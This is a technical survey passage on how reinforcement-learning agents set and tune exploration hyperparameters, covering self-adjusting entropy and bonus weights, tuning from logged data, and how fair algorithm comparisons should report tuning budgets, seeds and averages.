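Some recent agents come close to meeting the benchmark's requirements. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3, which has 41 hyperparameters, on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. It beat many agents that specialists had tuned for a single group of tasks.

For exploration, the important design choice is how it scales returns. DreamerV3 keeps its entropy coefficient at 0.0003 and divides returns by

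$$\max(1,\; p_{95} - p_5)$$

where $p_5$ and $p_{95}$ are running estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. If returns spread over a range of 1,000, the agent shrinks them to a range of about 1, so the same coefficient works in games that score in ones and games that score in thousands. The lower limit of 1 stops the agent from magnifying noise before it has found any reward. It also means that a task whose returns span only 0.01 gets no rescaling, and the entropy term is then 100 times as strong relative to the returns. The unit of reward still matters, but only below the limit.

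TD-MPC2, an agent from Hansen, Su and Wang, handled 104 continuous-control tasks with one configuration. That configuration uses a formula to set the discount factor from the episode length, with values rising from 0.95 for short episodes to 0.995 for long ones. The value still differs between environments, but experimenters do not have to search for it because they know the episode length in advance.

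These results show that one configuration can outperform competing methods, but they don't rule out further gains from tuning separately for each task. Measuring those gains requires a sweep in each task. Adding the design choices to other agents one at a time also does not reliably reduce sensitivity. When Adkins and colleagues added percentile scaling to PPO, its hyperparameter sensitivity increased.

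### A temperature that adjusts itself

Celik, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DIME* that a fixed entropy coefficient needs tuning in each environment because it has to suit both the size of the rewards and the number of dimensions in an action. When they trained a simulated dog to run, a coefficient of 0.001 worked best. At 0.1 the agent learned nothing, and at 0.00001 or below it explored too little and converged on a worse gait. In their main experiments, they used SAC's method for adjusting the coefficient automatically.

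The adjustment starts from a different question. The experimenter no longer decides how much return a unit of entropy is worth, but sets a minimum entropy $\bar H$ and asks for the best return that respects it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] \ge \bar H$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\alpha \ge 0$ for breaking the constraint:

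$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] - \bar H\right)$$

For any fixed $\alpha$, the term $\alpha\bar H$ is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises return plus $\alpha$ times entropy. The price is the entropy coefficient. To find the right price, differentiate with respect to $\alpha$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] - \bar H$, and take small steps downhill:

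$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \alpha - \eta\left(\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] - \bar H\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. $\alpha$ falls when the policy's entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. It settles when the entropy matches the target, or at zero if the policy is random enough without an entropy bonus. In practice, the agent alternates small updates to the policy and to $\alpha$ instead of solving for the best policy at each value of $\alpha$.

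Adjusting $\alpha$ automatically to meet a target entropy removes the effect of the reward unit, so the experimenter doesn't have to know the reward scale. For example, in a one-step choice between two actions, one of which gives no reward, an agent with a target entropy of 0.3 ends up taking the better action 91% of the time. The value of $\alpha$ settles at about 0.43 if the better action's reward is 1, and at about 0.0043 if it is 0.01.

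But someone still has to choose the target of 0.3. If the agent has that entropy in every state, it succeeds about once in 11,000 attempts on the narrow path, where one wrong move in 100 steps ends the attempt. Lowering the target to 0.03 raises the success rate to 62%. On the five-step detour, the same change cuts the chance of success from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 430 billion, while the highest possible target, 0.69, raises it to 1 in 32. The narrow path therefore needs a low target and the detour needs a high one, as with epsilon.

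An agent could in principle meet an average entropy target by acting precisely in some states and randomly in others, but using a single temperature for all states doesn't encourage this. SAC with automatic temperature tuning still performed worse than PPO on tasks that need precise control.

For robots, the usual target entropy is −1 for each dimension of the action (entropy can be negative for continuous actions). If each motor takes a command between −1 and 1, this is as random as choosing each command uniformly from an interval 0.37 wide. Unlike a fixed coefficient, the rule adapts to the number of motors, but it sets the same target for two robots with the same number of motors, even if one's task needs more precise movements.

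Newer methods also adjust the temperature automatically. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) made this possible for their agent by deriving a lower bound on a diffusion policy's entropy. They contrast their method with QAM, a related method whose users tune a temperature for each task.

One experiment with simulated humanoids suggests that a policy can still be too random after training. When the trained agent proposed 16 actions and took the one with the highest estimated value, it scored higher than all the other methods. Without this step, one competing method scored slightly higher. Some of the gain may come from the value estimates picking better actions rather than from the reduced randomness itself.

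Automatic adjustment solves the problem of reward units, but the choice of target still depends on the environment. This is still progress because the target has a usable default, unlike a coefficient in unknown reward units.

### A bonus weight that adjusts itself

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, applied the same idea to exploration bonuses. Their method, EIPO, maximises task reward plus bonus while requiring the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus.

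Nobody knows that best return in advance, so the agent trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a yardstick. The condition again gets a price, $w \ge 0$, and the exploring policy learns from

$$(1+w)\,r + \beta_0\, b$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus and $\beta_0$ is a fixed coefficient. Dividing by $1+w$ gives the effective bonus coefficient:

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0}{1+w}$$

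If the exploring policy earns less task reward than the yardstick, $w$ rises and the bonus counts for less. At $w = 9$, the bonus coefficient is a tenth of $\beta_0$. If the exploring policy earns more, $w$ falls, but it can't go below zero, so the coefficient never exceeds $\beta_0$.

The two policies take turns collecting data, and the agent estimates each policy's return from the data the other collected. This saves many training steps, but the estimates are reliable only while the policies behave similarly.

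Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small maze where a goal at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Dots in a corridor at the bottom move to random places at the start of each episode, so they keep producing bonuses. The dots distracted an agent with an ordinary random-network-distillation bonus. With EIPO, $w$ fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off around the time the agent found the goal, and rose after a million steps as the agent's return increased.

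They then trained on 61 Atari games, with the same starting value of $w$ in all of them and at least five seeds per game. Their main measure is the chance that one method beats another, over runs and games:

| Comparison | Chance that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus against no bonus | 49% |
| EIPO against no bonus | 65% |
| EIPO against a bonus that fades on a fixed schedule | 59% |

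The 95% interval for EIPO against no bonus runs from 62% to 67%, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but this measure can't show how large the advantage is in points.

The exploration parameter changed differently in each game. In most games it rose, so the agent explored less as training went on. In some it fell, and in Carnival a late fall came with a jump in the score. No single fixed schedule could match all of these changes. The differences alone show that the adjustment responds to the game, but not that it was the best one for each game.

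Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing EIPO with an ordinary bonus tuned separately for each game. They tried several coefficients for the bonus in a few games, and EIPO still outperformed it. They suggest that no constant coefficient can match one that changes during training. However, the search was small, and its results were hard to predict. In James Bond, which researchers consider easy to explore, a large bonus worked better than a small one.

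EIPO also did well on the easy games without doing worse on the hard ones. In games where the ordinary bonus helped, its average score was 436 on a scale based on PPO's results, compared with 427 for the bonus with normalised task rewards. The intervals for both run from about 100 to over 850, so this is evidence that EIPO did no obvious harm in those games, but not that it helped.

EIPO still has hyperparameters to set. Chen and colleagues picked the bonus coefficient that worked best across the Atari games and used it for EIPO too. They also had to set the starting value of $w$ and the size of its updates. When they kept those two values but switched to the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, EIPO's improvements were less consistent. Either that bonus is worse, or the values depend on the type of bonus. The second possibility would be fairly good for experimenters, who could tune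 once for each type of bonus and reuse the values in every game.

### Exploring only when the task allows it

Adjusting the weight on exploration takes time, and a single weight applies to every step of an episode. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such a weight in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*. They trained teams of agents, in which too much exploration is especially harmful because one agent's exploratory actions can ruin what its teammates have learned.

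Their method, EFXplorer, rewrites the problem in epigraph form, which means adding a variable for the level that an objective has to reach. Here the variable is a budget $z$ for each agent: the amount of novelty it should collect in an episode. At each step, the agent compares two estimates. One is the action's advantage for the task, $A$, compared with what the team usually does. The other is the novelty surplus $S$, the novelty the agent expects to collect from now on minus what remains of its budget. It learns from whichever limits it:

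$$\min(A,\; S)$$

If an action is bad for the task ($A = -1$) but leads somewhere new ($S = 2$), the agent learns from the task advantage and avoids the action. If the action is good for the task ($A = 1$) but the agent is short of novelty ($S = -0.5$), it learns from novelty instead. The agent makes this choice at every step, so it can explore in one part of an episode and concentrate on the task in another.

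The budget changes after each batch of episodes. The program looks only at episodes whose task return beat a running reference, finds the one with the most novelty, $\hat z$, and moves the budget towards it:

$$z \leftarrow \rho\,\hat z + (1-\rho)\,z$$

Son and colleagues used a method with no bonus coefficient, but they still set its update rate, $\rho$, according to the task. With their main learning algorithm, they used 0.7 in two tasks with simple moving particles, 0.3 in simulated battles, and either 0.1 or 0.4 in four tasks with simulated physics. They explain that low rates are more efficient in simple tasks, while high rates speed up discovery where agents must pass through a bottleneck.

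The rate $\rho$ may be easier to tune than a bonus coefficient. When four agents had to push a heavy package, changing $\rho$ mainly affected how fast they learned, while bonus coefficients that were slightly too high ruined performance and low ones produced no exploration. In a narrow corridor, a coefficient of 0.1 worked, but 0.02 and 1 did worse. A rate also has to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves a much smaller range to search.

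Other tasks showed smaller differences. Son and colleagues tested five update rates and five bonus coefficients with five seeds each in two tasks where the tuned methods did about equally well. In a game of tag, the average normalised return was 1.00 for EFXplorer and 0.99 for the ordinary bonus, and returns varied between settings by about 0.03 for both. In a wheel-spinning task, both averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation between settings of 0.13 for EFXplorer and 0.19 for the ordinary bonus. An experimenter with only these two tasks would have little reason to switch to EFXplorer.

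EFXplorer's clearest gain came in a battle of five soldiers against six. After 20 million steps, its normalised return was 0.80, compared with about 0.3 for agents with bonus coefficients of 0.1 and 1. The agents with the larger coefficient split up and died early, while those using EFXplorer stayed together and lured small groups of enemies forward. Son and colleagues compared only those two coefficients in this analysis, so a better one may exist.

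The method can also depend on the unit of reward without the user noticing, because $\min(A, S)$ compares a quantity measured in task reward with one measured in novelty. Suppose $A = 0.5$ and $S = 2$, so the agent learns from the task. If the task rewards were ten times larger, $A$ would be 5 and the agent would learn from novelty instead. Larger rewards would then lead to more exploration, whereas with a fixed bonus coefficient they lead to less. The sign of $A$ doesn't depend on the unit, so the protection against harmful actions remains whenever the surplus is positive. For the package task, Son and colleagues multiplied the reward by 20 to make it comparable with other benchmarks, and a user with a new environment may have to make a similar choice.

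EFXplorer takes about 1.7 times as long to train as the same algorithm without it and uses about twice the memory. Trying two bonus coefficients would take about the same time, so EFXplorer saves computation only when an experimenter would otherwise have to try more than two.

### Tuning in a model learned from logs

Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, point out that self-adjusting methods make tuning easier but have hyperparameters of their own. The researchers still search for good settings, but they do it outside the real environment. Their example is a water-treatment plant with years of records from human operators, where letting an agent try bad settings would be unacceptable.

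The experimenter uses the records to build a calibration model, a simulator that predicts what happens after each action. For each candidate setting, an agent learns from scratch in the model several times. One agent then starts learning in the real plant, using the setting with the best average return. The model only has to rank the settings roughly correctly, so it can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to teach an agent how to run the plant.

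Even so, the agent takes thousands of steps in the model, and small errors can add up until the simulated plant reaches a state that no real plant could. Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the model from the records themselves. Their model finds the recorded situations most similar to the present one and continues from what happened next, so every simulated state really occurred.

They also prove a limit on how much the method can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the agent learns for $T$ steps, and the model's errors are at most $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for the probabilities of the next state. For a choice between two settings with $n$ simulated runs each, the chosen setting's total reward falls short of the better one's by at most

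$$2\varepsilon_r T + \varepsilon_p\, r_{\max} T^2 + r_{\max} T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The most the agent could possibly earn is $r_{\max}T$. Dividing by that turns the middle term into $\varepsilon_p T$, so over 10,000 steps the guarantee is empty unless $\varepsilon_p$ is below 1 in 10,000. The last term is large too. Even with a perfect model, 30 runs per setting and 95% confidence give a limit of 54% of the maximum reward, and bringing it down to 5% takes about 3,500 runs.

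These are worst cases, and Wang and colleagues call the result a sanity check. They expect performance to change smoothly with each hyperparameter, so the model only has to separate a broad group of good settings from the bad ones. The squared $T$ still shows that the method is most likely to fail over long periods of learning with an inaccurate model.

Because an agent can practise in the model only for a limited time, the method is expected to work best for hyperparameters that matter early in training and less later, such as an initial learning rate. The starting value of a decaying epsilon is also of this kind, but a constant bonus coefficient isn't, because too large a value can do the most harm late in training, when the agent should be returning to the goal.

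A more basic problem with exploration parameters is that the records contain only what somebody has already tried. Suppose a certain pump speed would save a fifth of the plant's energy, but no operator ever used it. An agent can't discover the saving in the model, however much it explores. More exploration only lowers its simulated return, so the search picks a setting that explores very little. In the real plant, an agent with that setting might never find the better speed.

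The experimenter has to decide what the model should predict for actions that the records don't cover. If it predicts bad outcomes, the search favours cautious agents, and if it predicts good ones, the search favours agents that explore. Wang and colleagues consider both choices reasonable and expect the right one to depend on the environment and the hyperparameter. For an exploration parameter, this assumption alone could determine the result of the search.

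## What a fair comparison has to report

Tuning one algorithm more than another can make it look better even when the two perform equally well. Suppose that at every setting, both algorithms' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A research group tries five settings of the first algorithm and 50 of the second, runs each setting once and reports each algorithm's best score. On average, the best score will be about 61.6 for the first algorithm and 72.5 for the second. The second has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher, because the highest score is equally likely to come from any of the 55 runs.

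Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Running the two chosen settings again with new seeds removes the bias, and both averages return to 50. Using more seeds during tuning reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With ten runs per setting, the best averages are about 53.7 and 57.1, so the second algorithm still leads by more than 3 points.

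### How far scores fall on new seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu measured this drop in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum with three automated methods: random search, PB2, and DEHB, which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary algorithm. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. The table gives average results for searches that used a single seed. The scores are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better:

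| Method | Acrobot, tuning seed | Acrobot, new seeds | Pendulum, tuning seed | Pendulum, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |

On Pendulum, the three methods ranked in exactly the opposite order on the new seeds. Results varied a lot between repeated searches, especially for PB2, so the size of each drop is uncertain. Tuning on more seeds helped only up to a point. For random search on Acrobot, the score on new seeds improved from 137 to 99 with three tuning seeds, but was no better with five or ten.

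Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu also warn against a less obvious version of the error, in which researchers report their own algorithm's results on the seeds they tuned it on and the baselines' results on new seeds. To rule this out, a paper has to list the seeds used for tuning and the seeds used for testing.

Testing on new seeds gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that tuning picked the wrong setting. A hundred test runs can give a very narrow interval around the score of a mediocre setting. The thorough solution is to repeat the whole search several times and report how much the results vary.

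Patterson and colleagues suggest a version that needs less compute. It resamples the existing tuning runs, picks the best setting in each resample and records that setting's average. This shows how unstable the choice is, but the recorded averages are still too high. With ten runs of each of 50 identical settings, they would be about 60 when the true average is 50. Scoring each chosen setting on separate test runs would avoid this.

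### New seeds don't correct unequal tuning

Now suppose the settings do differ. Their true scores are spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and repeated runs of the same setting always give the same score. The best of five still averages 61.6 and the best of 50 still averages 72.5, but this time rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds gives the same scores. The second algorithm does score higher, but only because more of its settings were tried.

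In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a simple agent called DeepQ appeared to be much better at Lunar Lander than a freely available version of DQN with default settings chosen for another environment. DQN's performance improved greatly once they retuned it for Lunar Lander.

Patterson and colleagues also repeated, with 30 runs instead of five, a well-known comparison from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, in which SAC beat DDPG on HalfCheetah. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average return was lower than the published one. They then found that several examples in the published code began with 10,000 completely random actions, which the paper hadn't mentioned. When they added this exploration phase, SAC's average was close to the published one, although the runs still varied more.

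DDPG also did much better than in the original paper once it had tuned hyperparameters and different exploration noise. Without the random phase, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. Adding the phase to both agents significantly improved both, so if only SAC had used it, the effect of an exploration setting would have looked like an advantage of the algorithm. Tuning may not fully explain DDPG's low published score, because Patterson and colleagues also found a possible software bug that could have disadvantaged it.

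### The same budget for every algorithm

An equal tuning budget means the same number of settings, seeds and training steps for each algorithm, including the baselines. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, Patterson and colleagues suggest trying, for example, six values for the first and a three-by-two grid for the second. The second algorithm gets a coarser search, which is fair if the question is how well each one does after limited tuning. An equal budget can still be too small. In the JumpStart study, 25 to 50 trials were enough to find good settings on continuous control, but not to determine the ranking of the algorithms.

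Versions of one algorithm need equal tuning budgets too. To find out whether an exploration bonus helps, researchers often remove it and leave everything else unchanged. But they may have chosen epsilon to work alongside the bonus, and the agent might need a higher value without the bonus. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) avoids this problem by giving each of eight versions of an agent called AVG its own search of 300 settings, with ten seeds per setting. The versions use different combinations of normalisation and scaling.

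Few groups can run searches of that size, but automated methods may need fewer trials than tuning by hand. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu compared four of them with published settings on three simulated robots and three games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Tuning IDAAC, the agent used for the games, had originally taken 810 runs. With a budget of 64 runs, DEHB, one of the four methods, had an average rank of 1.0 on the games, compared with 1.3 for the published settings. With 16 runs, the ranks were 1.7 and 2.0. DEHB also ranked ahead of the published settings on the robots with both budgets.

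These results support DEHB more than automated tuning in general. With 64 runs, random search ranked below the published settings in both groups of environments. Six environments is also a small sample, and average ranks don't show how many points separated the methods.

Like Hyperband, DEHB drops unpromising settings after short runs. This could favour a weakly exploring algorithm over a strongly exploring one even if both had the same budget, because strong exploration can delay the rise in return. Researchers who use such a method should report the length of its shortest runs and check a few discarded settings at full length.

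### The search range and the rule for choosing

A best value of 0.1 means little unless the reader knows which other values the researchers tried. Hakhverdyan (2024), in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, tuned epsilon between 0.1 and 0.9 for a variant of DQN on Mountain Car. Random search had trouble finding a good value, while Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting, found one from the start.

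Hakhverdyan notes that the optimiser usually spends its first few trials at the ends of the range. If the best available epsilon was 0.1, these trials alone could explain the quick success, and a lower value might have worked better. Readers can consider these possibilities only because the thesis reports the range.

In their checklist, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu ask researchers to report the range of every hyperparameter and to explain why if two algorithms use different ranges for the same one. They also ask for the tuning method, the measure it optimised, the chosen settings and the code for the search. Patterson and colleagues recommend extending a range when the best value is at its end.

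The best parameter value can depend on the measure used. In the earlier example of two training curves, weak exploration had the higher average return over 8 million steps, but strong exploration had the higher final return. A group that chooses its measure after seeing the results can therefore pick whichever one favours its own algorithm.

Reporting the best score from any point in training hides later collapses. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues trained a simple linear agent on 60 Atari games. In Centipede, its average score was about 15,600 after 100 million frames and 1,200 after 200 million. They recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes before each of several fixed points in training. They used the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

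### All the environments, and more than one average

In the Atari protocol of Machado and colleagues (2018), researchers choose hyperparameters on a few training games, then report results for the full set of games with those hyperparameters fixed. The original training games were Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The full tables mark the training games, so a reader can see how well an agent does in games that had no influence on its settings.

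Tuning only on the five training games keeps the test games unseen, but it doesn't make the training games representative. Machado and colleagues name Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Pitfall and Tennis as especially difficult to explore, and none of them is among the five. An exploration parameter chosen on the five could be far too low for these four. The cross-environment benchmark of Patterson and colleagues avoids this problem by tuning on every environment, but that leaves no unseen environments for the test.

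Leaving out environments can also make one algorithm look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose algorithms A and B are identical, and each has five new runs in each of 20 environments, with a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. If a paper shows only the six environments where A did best relative to B, A appears to lead by about 7 points on average.

Even when a paper includes all the environments, the type of average can still decide whether a method appears to help, particularly for exploration. Suppose a bonus raises the score from 0 to 1 in two hard games out of 20 and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 in the other 18. The mean rises from 0.72 to 0.775. The interquartile mean falls from 0.80 to 0.75, because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and so excludes the two hard games both before and after the change. Robust averages are useful because one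 freak result can't dominate them, but here the two extreme games are the reason to use the bonus. A paper about exploration should report both averages and the score in each game.

Every average also needs a confidence interval, though the interval can be unreliable when there are few runs. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated 1,000 comparisons of four algorithms in nine small environments and calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping (resampling the runs). With ten runs per algorithm and environment, the intervals failed in 11% of the comparisons instead of the intended 5%, and they detected only 11% of the differences between pairs of algorithms. With 100 runs, they failed in 8% of the comparisons and detected 74% of the differences.

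Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs, which is feasible in small environments but not for 200 million frames of Atari. Researchers with fewer runs can increase precision by giving both algorithms the same environment seeds and calculating an interval for the difference, as Patterson and colleagues suggest. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. The reduction may be smaller when the algorithms explore differently, because they soon visit different states even if they start from the same one.

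### Whether the agent was exploring when it was scored

On the narrow path of 100 steps, an agent with perfect ratings reaches the goal 61% of the time at epsilon = 0.01 and every time at epsilon = 0. A comparison that scores one agent during training at epsilon = 0.01 and another in a separate test at epsilon = 0 could therefore show a gap of 39 percentage points between two agents that had learned the same thing.

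Machado and colleagues prefer scores from training, because an agent should perform well while it learns. With a separate test, an agent could explore throughout training, collect almost no reward and still score well on the test. They kept nearly all of DQN's original hyperparameters, but set the exploration parameter epsilon to 0.01 because their experiment had no separate test phase.

Switching exploration off for a test doesn't always raise the score. Machado and colleagues note that on Atari, agents that take occasional random actions tend to do better than agents that always take the best-rated one. A paper should therefore give the value of epsilon, or the amount of noise, used in both training and testing. Reporting both training and test scores lets readers use the one that fits their purpose. One common error that Patterson and colleagues list is using test scores as evidence of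 how well an agent performs while learning.

### Counting the steps spent on tuning

A training curve usually starts at zero steps, even if the researchers have already used billions of steps to choose the settings. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) raises the question of whether a fair measure of how much data an algorithm needs should include the runs used to test every hyperparameter setting. In the AVG experiment, testing 300 settings with ten seeds each and 2 million steps per run took 6 billion steps for each version in each environment, 600 times as many as a single final run of 10 million steps.

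These steps only add computing time if the aim is to find the best policy for a simulator, but they count toward the data an agent needs if it has to learn in a real factory.

Hakhverdyan calls the usual practice hidden tuning and tests an alternative in which the agent has to tune itself within a fixed budget. In one version, the agent spends the first 2 million of its 3 million steps trying ten settings, learning from scratch for 200,000 steps with each. It then uses the best setting for the last million steps. All 3 million steps count towards its score.

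For SAC on HalfCheetah, tuning only the learning rate this way found a better setting than the default. Tuning five hyperparameters, including the entropy coefficient, did slightly better on HalfCheetah than tuning one, but notably worse on Walker2d. PPO did much worse when tuning seven hyperparameters than when tuning only the learning rate. With hidden tuning, extra hyperparameters can't hurt if the search is long enough, but here each one makes it harder to find a good setting before the steps run out.

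Two of SAC's five hyperparameters, the entropy coefficient and the reward scale, control the same balance between reward and entropy, so the search used part of a very small budget on two ways to make the same change. A version of the method that kept what the agent had learned from one trial to the next did about as well as the default settings, but no better.

### Scoring settings drawn at random

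Jordan and colleagues avoid tuning altogether. They point out that if every weight of a policy counted as a hyperparameter, a long enough search would find the best policy, and the algorithm would get a perfect score without learning anything. In their method, researchers define a range for each hyperparameter, and every run draws its settings at random from these ranges. The average score then reflects how well an algorithm works for someone who knows only the ranges.

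One method puts returns on a common scale by calculating the share of another algorithm's runs that each run beats. It then combines the environments by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environment and comparison algorithm that give it the lowest score. This makes it hard to raise an algorithm's score by adding environments that suit it.

Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times each in 15 small environments. Almost all could perform nearly optimally with a good setting, and they differed mainly in how often a random setting worked. Two algorithms that adjust their own step size scored 0.46 and 0.44, clearly ahead of the rest. PPO came last with 0.05, but the intervals for the bottom nine overlapped so much that their order means little.

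The result still depends on how the researchers draw the settings. Epsilon is below 0.1 in 10% of runs if they draw it evenly between 0 and 1, but in 67% of runs if they draw it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. An epsilon-greedy agent on a narrow path would score far higher with the second method, so researchers who score random settings have to publish the distribution as well as the range.

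### What published papers leave out

Many papers don't meet even the simplest of these standards. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They chose papers from leading venues or with many citations, and two reviewers checked each one:

| What the paper should report | Missing | Partly reported | Fully reported |
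|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter values | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |

These numbers apply to one field, may not be typical of others, and don't measure how many papers describe their tuning. A paper can list every value it used without giving the range searched or the number of settings tried. In slides on *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer notes that reinforcement-learning papers now tend to include their settings, but that the time spent tuning each method is still unclear.

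McFadden and colleagues also trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network. They compared a software library's default settings with three alternatives, which changed only the learning rate, only the discount factor, or only the clipping that limits the size of each policy update. They trained 20 agents per setting, and a single change made a drastic difference after 2.5 million steps. The agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving at that point, so a longer run might have changed how the settings ranked. None of the alternatives changed an exploration parameter, so the experiment supports reporting hyperparameters in general, but it isn't evidence for tuning exploration separately in each environment.

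The review encourages 20 or more runs but accepts a minimum of five, which is below the standard of Patterson and colleagues.

### A model report for one exploration parameter

The following report uses invented numbers. Researchers want to compare a new algorithm, which has an exploration bonus, with an epsilon-greedy baseline in four environments. They fixed the scoring scale in advance, with 0 for random actions and 1 for a reference agent.

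- **Values tried:** bonus coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with a default of 0.1. The baseline also gets five values of epsilon. All other hyperparameters stay at their published defaults.
- **Selection rule:** the highest average return over the last 10% of training, measured with exploration off.
- **Tuning budget:** ten seeds per value in each environment and 5 million steps per run. For each algorithm, that comes to 200 runs, or 1 billion steps.
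- **Final test:** 30 new seeds for each chosen value, also with exploration off.

| Environment | Default of 0.1 | Best single value, 0.01 | Best value for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 (coefficient 0) |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 (coefficient 0.01) |
| C | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.66 (coefficient 0.1) |
| D | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.70 (coefficient 0.001) |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

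The researchers then set these averages beside the baseline's, with a 95% interval for each difference:

| Score | New algorithm | Baseline | Difference | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.06 ± 0.03 | The baseline is better without any tuning |
| Best single value | 0.65 | 0.66 | −0.01 ± 0.03 | Neither is clearly better after tuning once for all four |
| Best value for each environment | 0.73 | 0.68 | +0.05 ± 0.03 | The new algorithm is better after a search in each environment |

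A paper that printed only the last row could accurately report that its algorithm beat the baseline, but the baseline would be better for someone who planned to use the default. The new algorithm gains 0.08 from separate tuning, compared with 0.02 for the baseline. Adkins and colleagues define this gain as an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity. Separate tuning takes 50 runs, or 250 million steps, in each environment, and reporting this lets readers judge whether the gain is worth the computation.

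Average scores can hide losses in individual environments. Moving from the default to the best single value improves the average but lowers the score in environment C from 0.66 to 0.40, so the default is the better choice for a task that resembles C.

The best single value's score is also a slightly optimistic estimate of how it would do in a fifth environment, because the researchers used all four to choose it. To support a claim about new environments, they could score each coefficient in an environment they didn't use to choose it, as Kleuker and colleagues did. The default's score needs no such correction if its designers chose the default without using any of the four.
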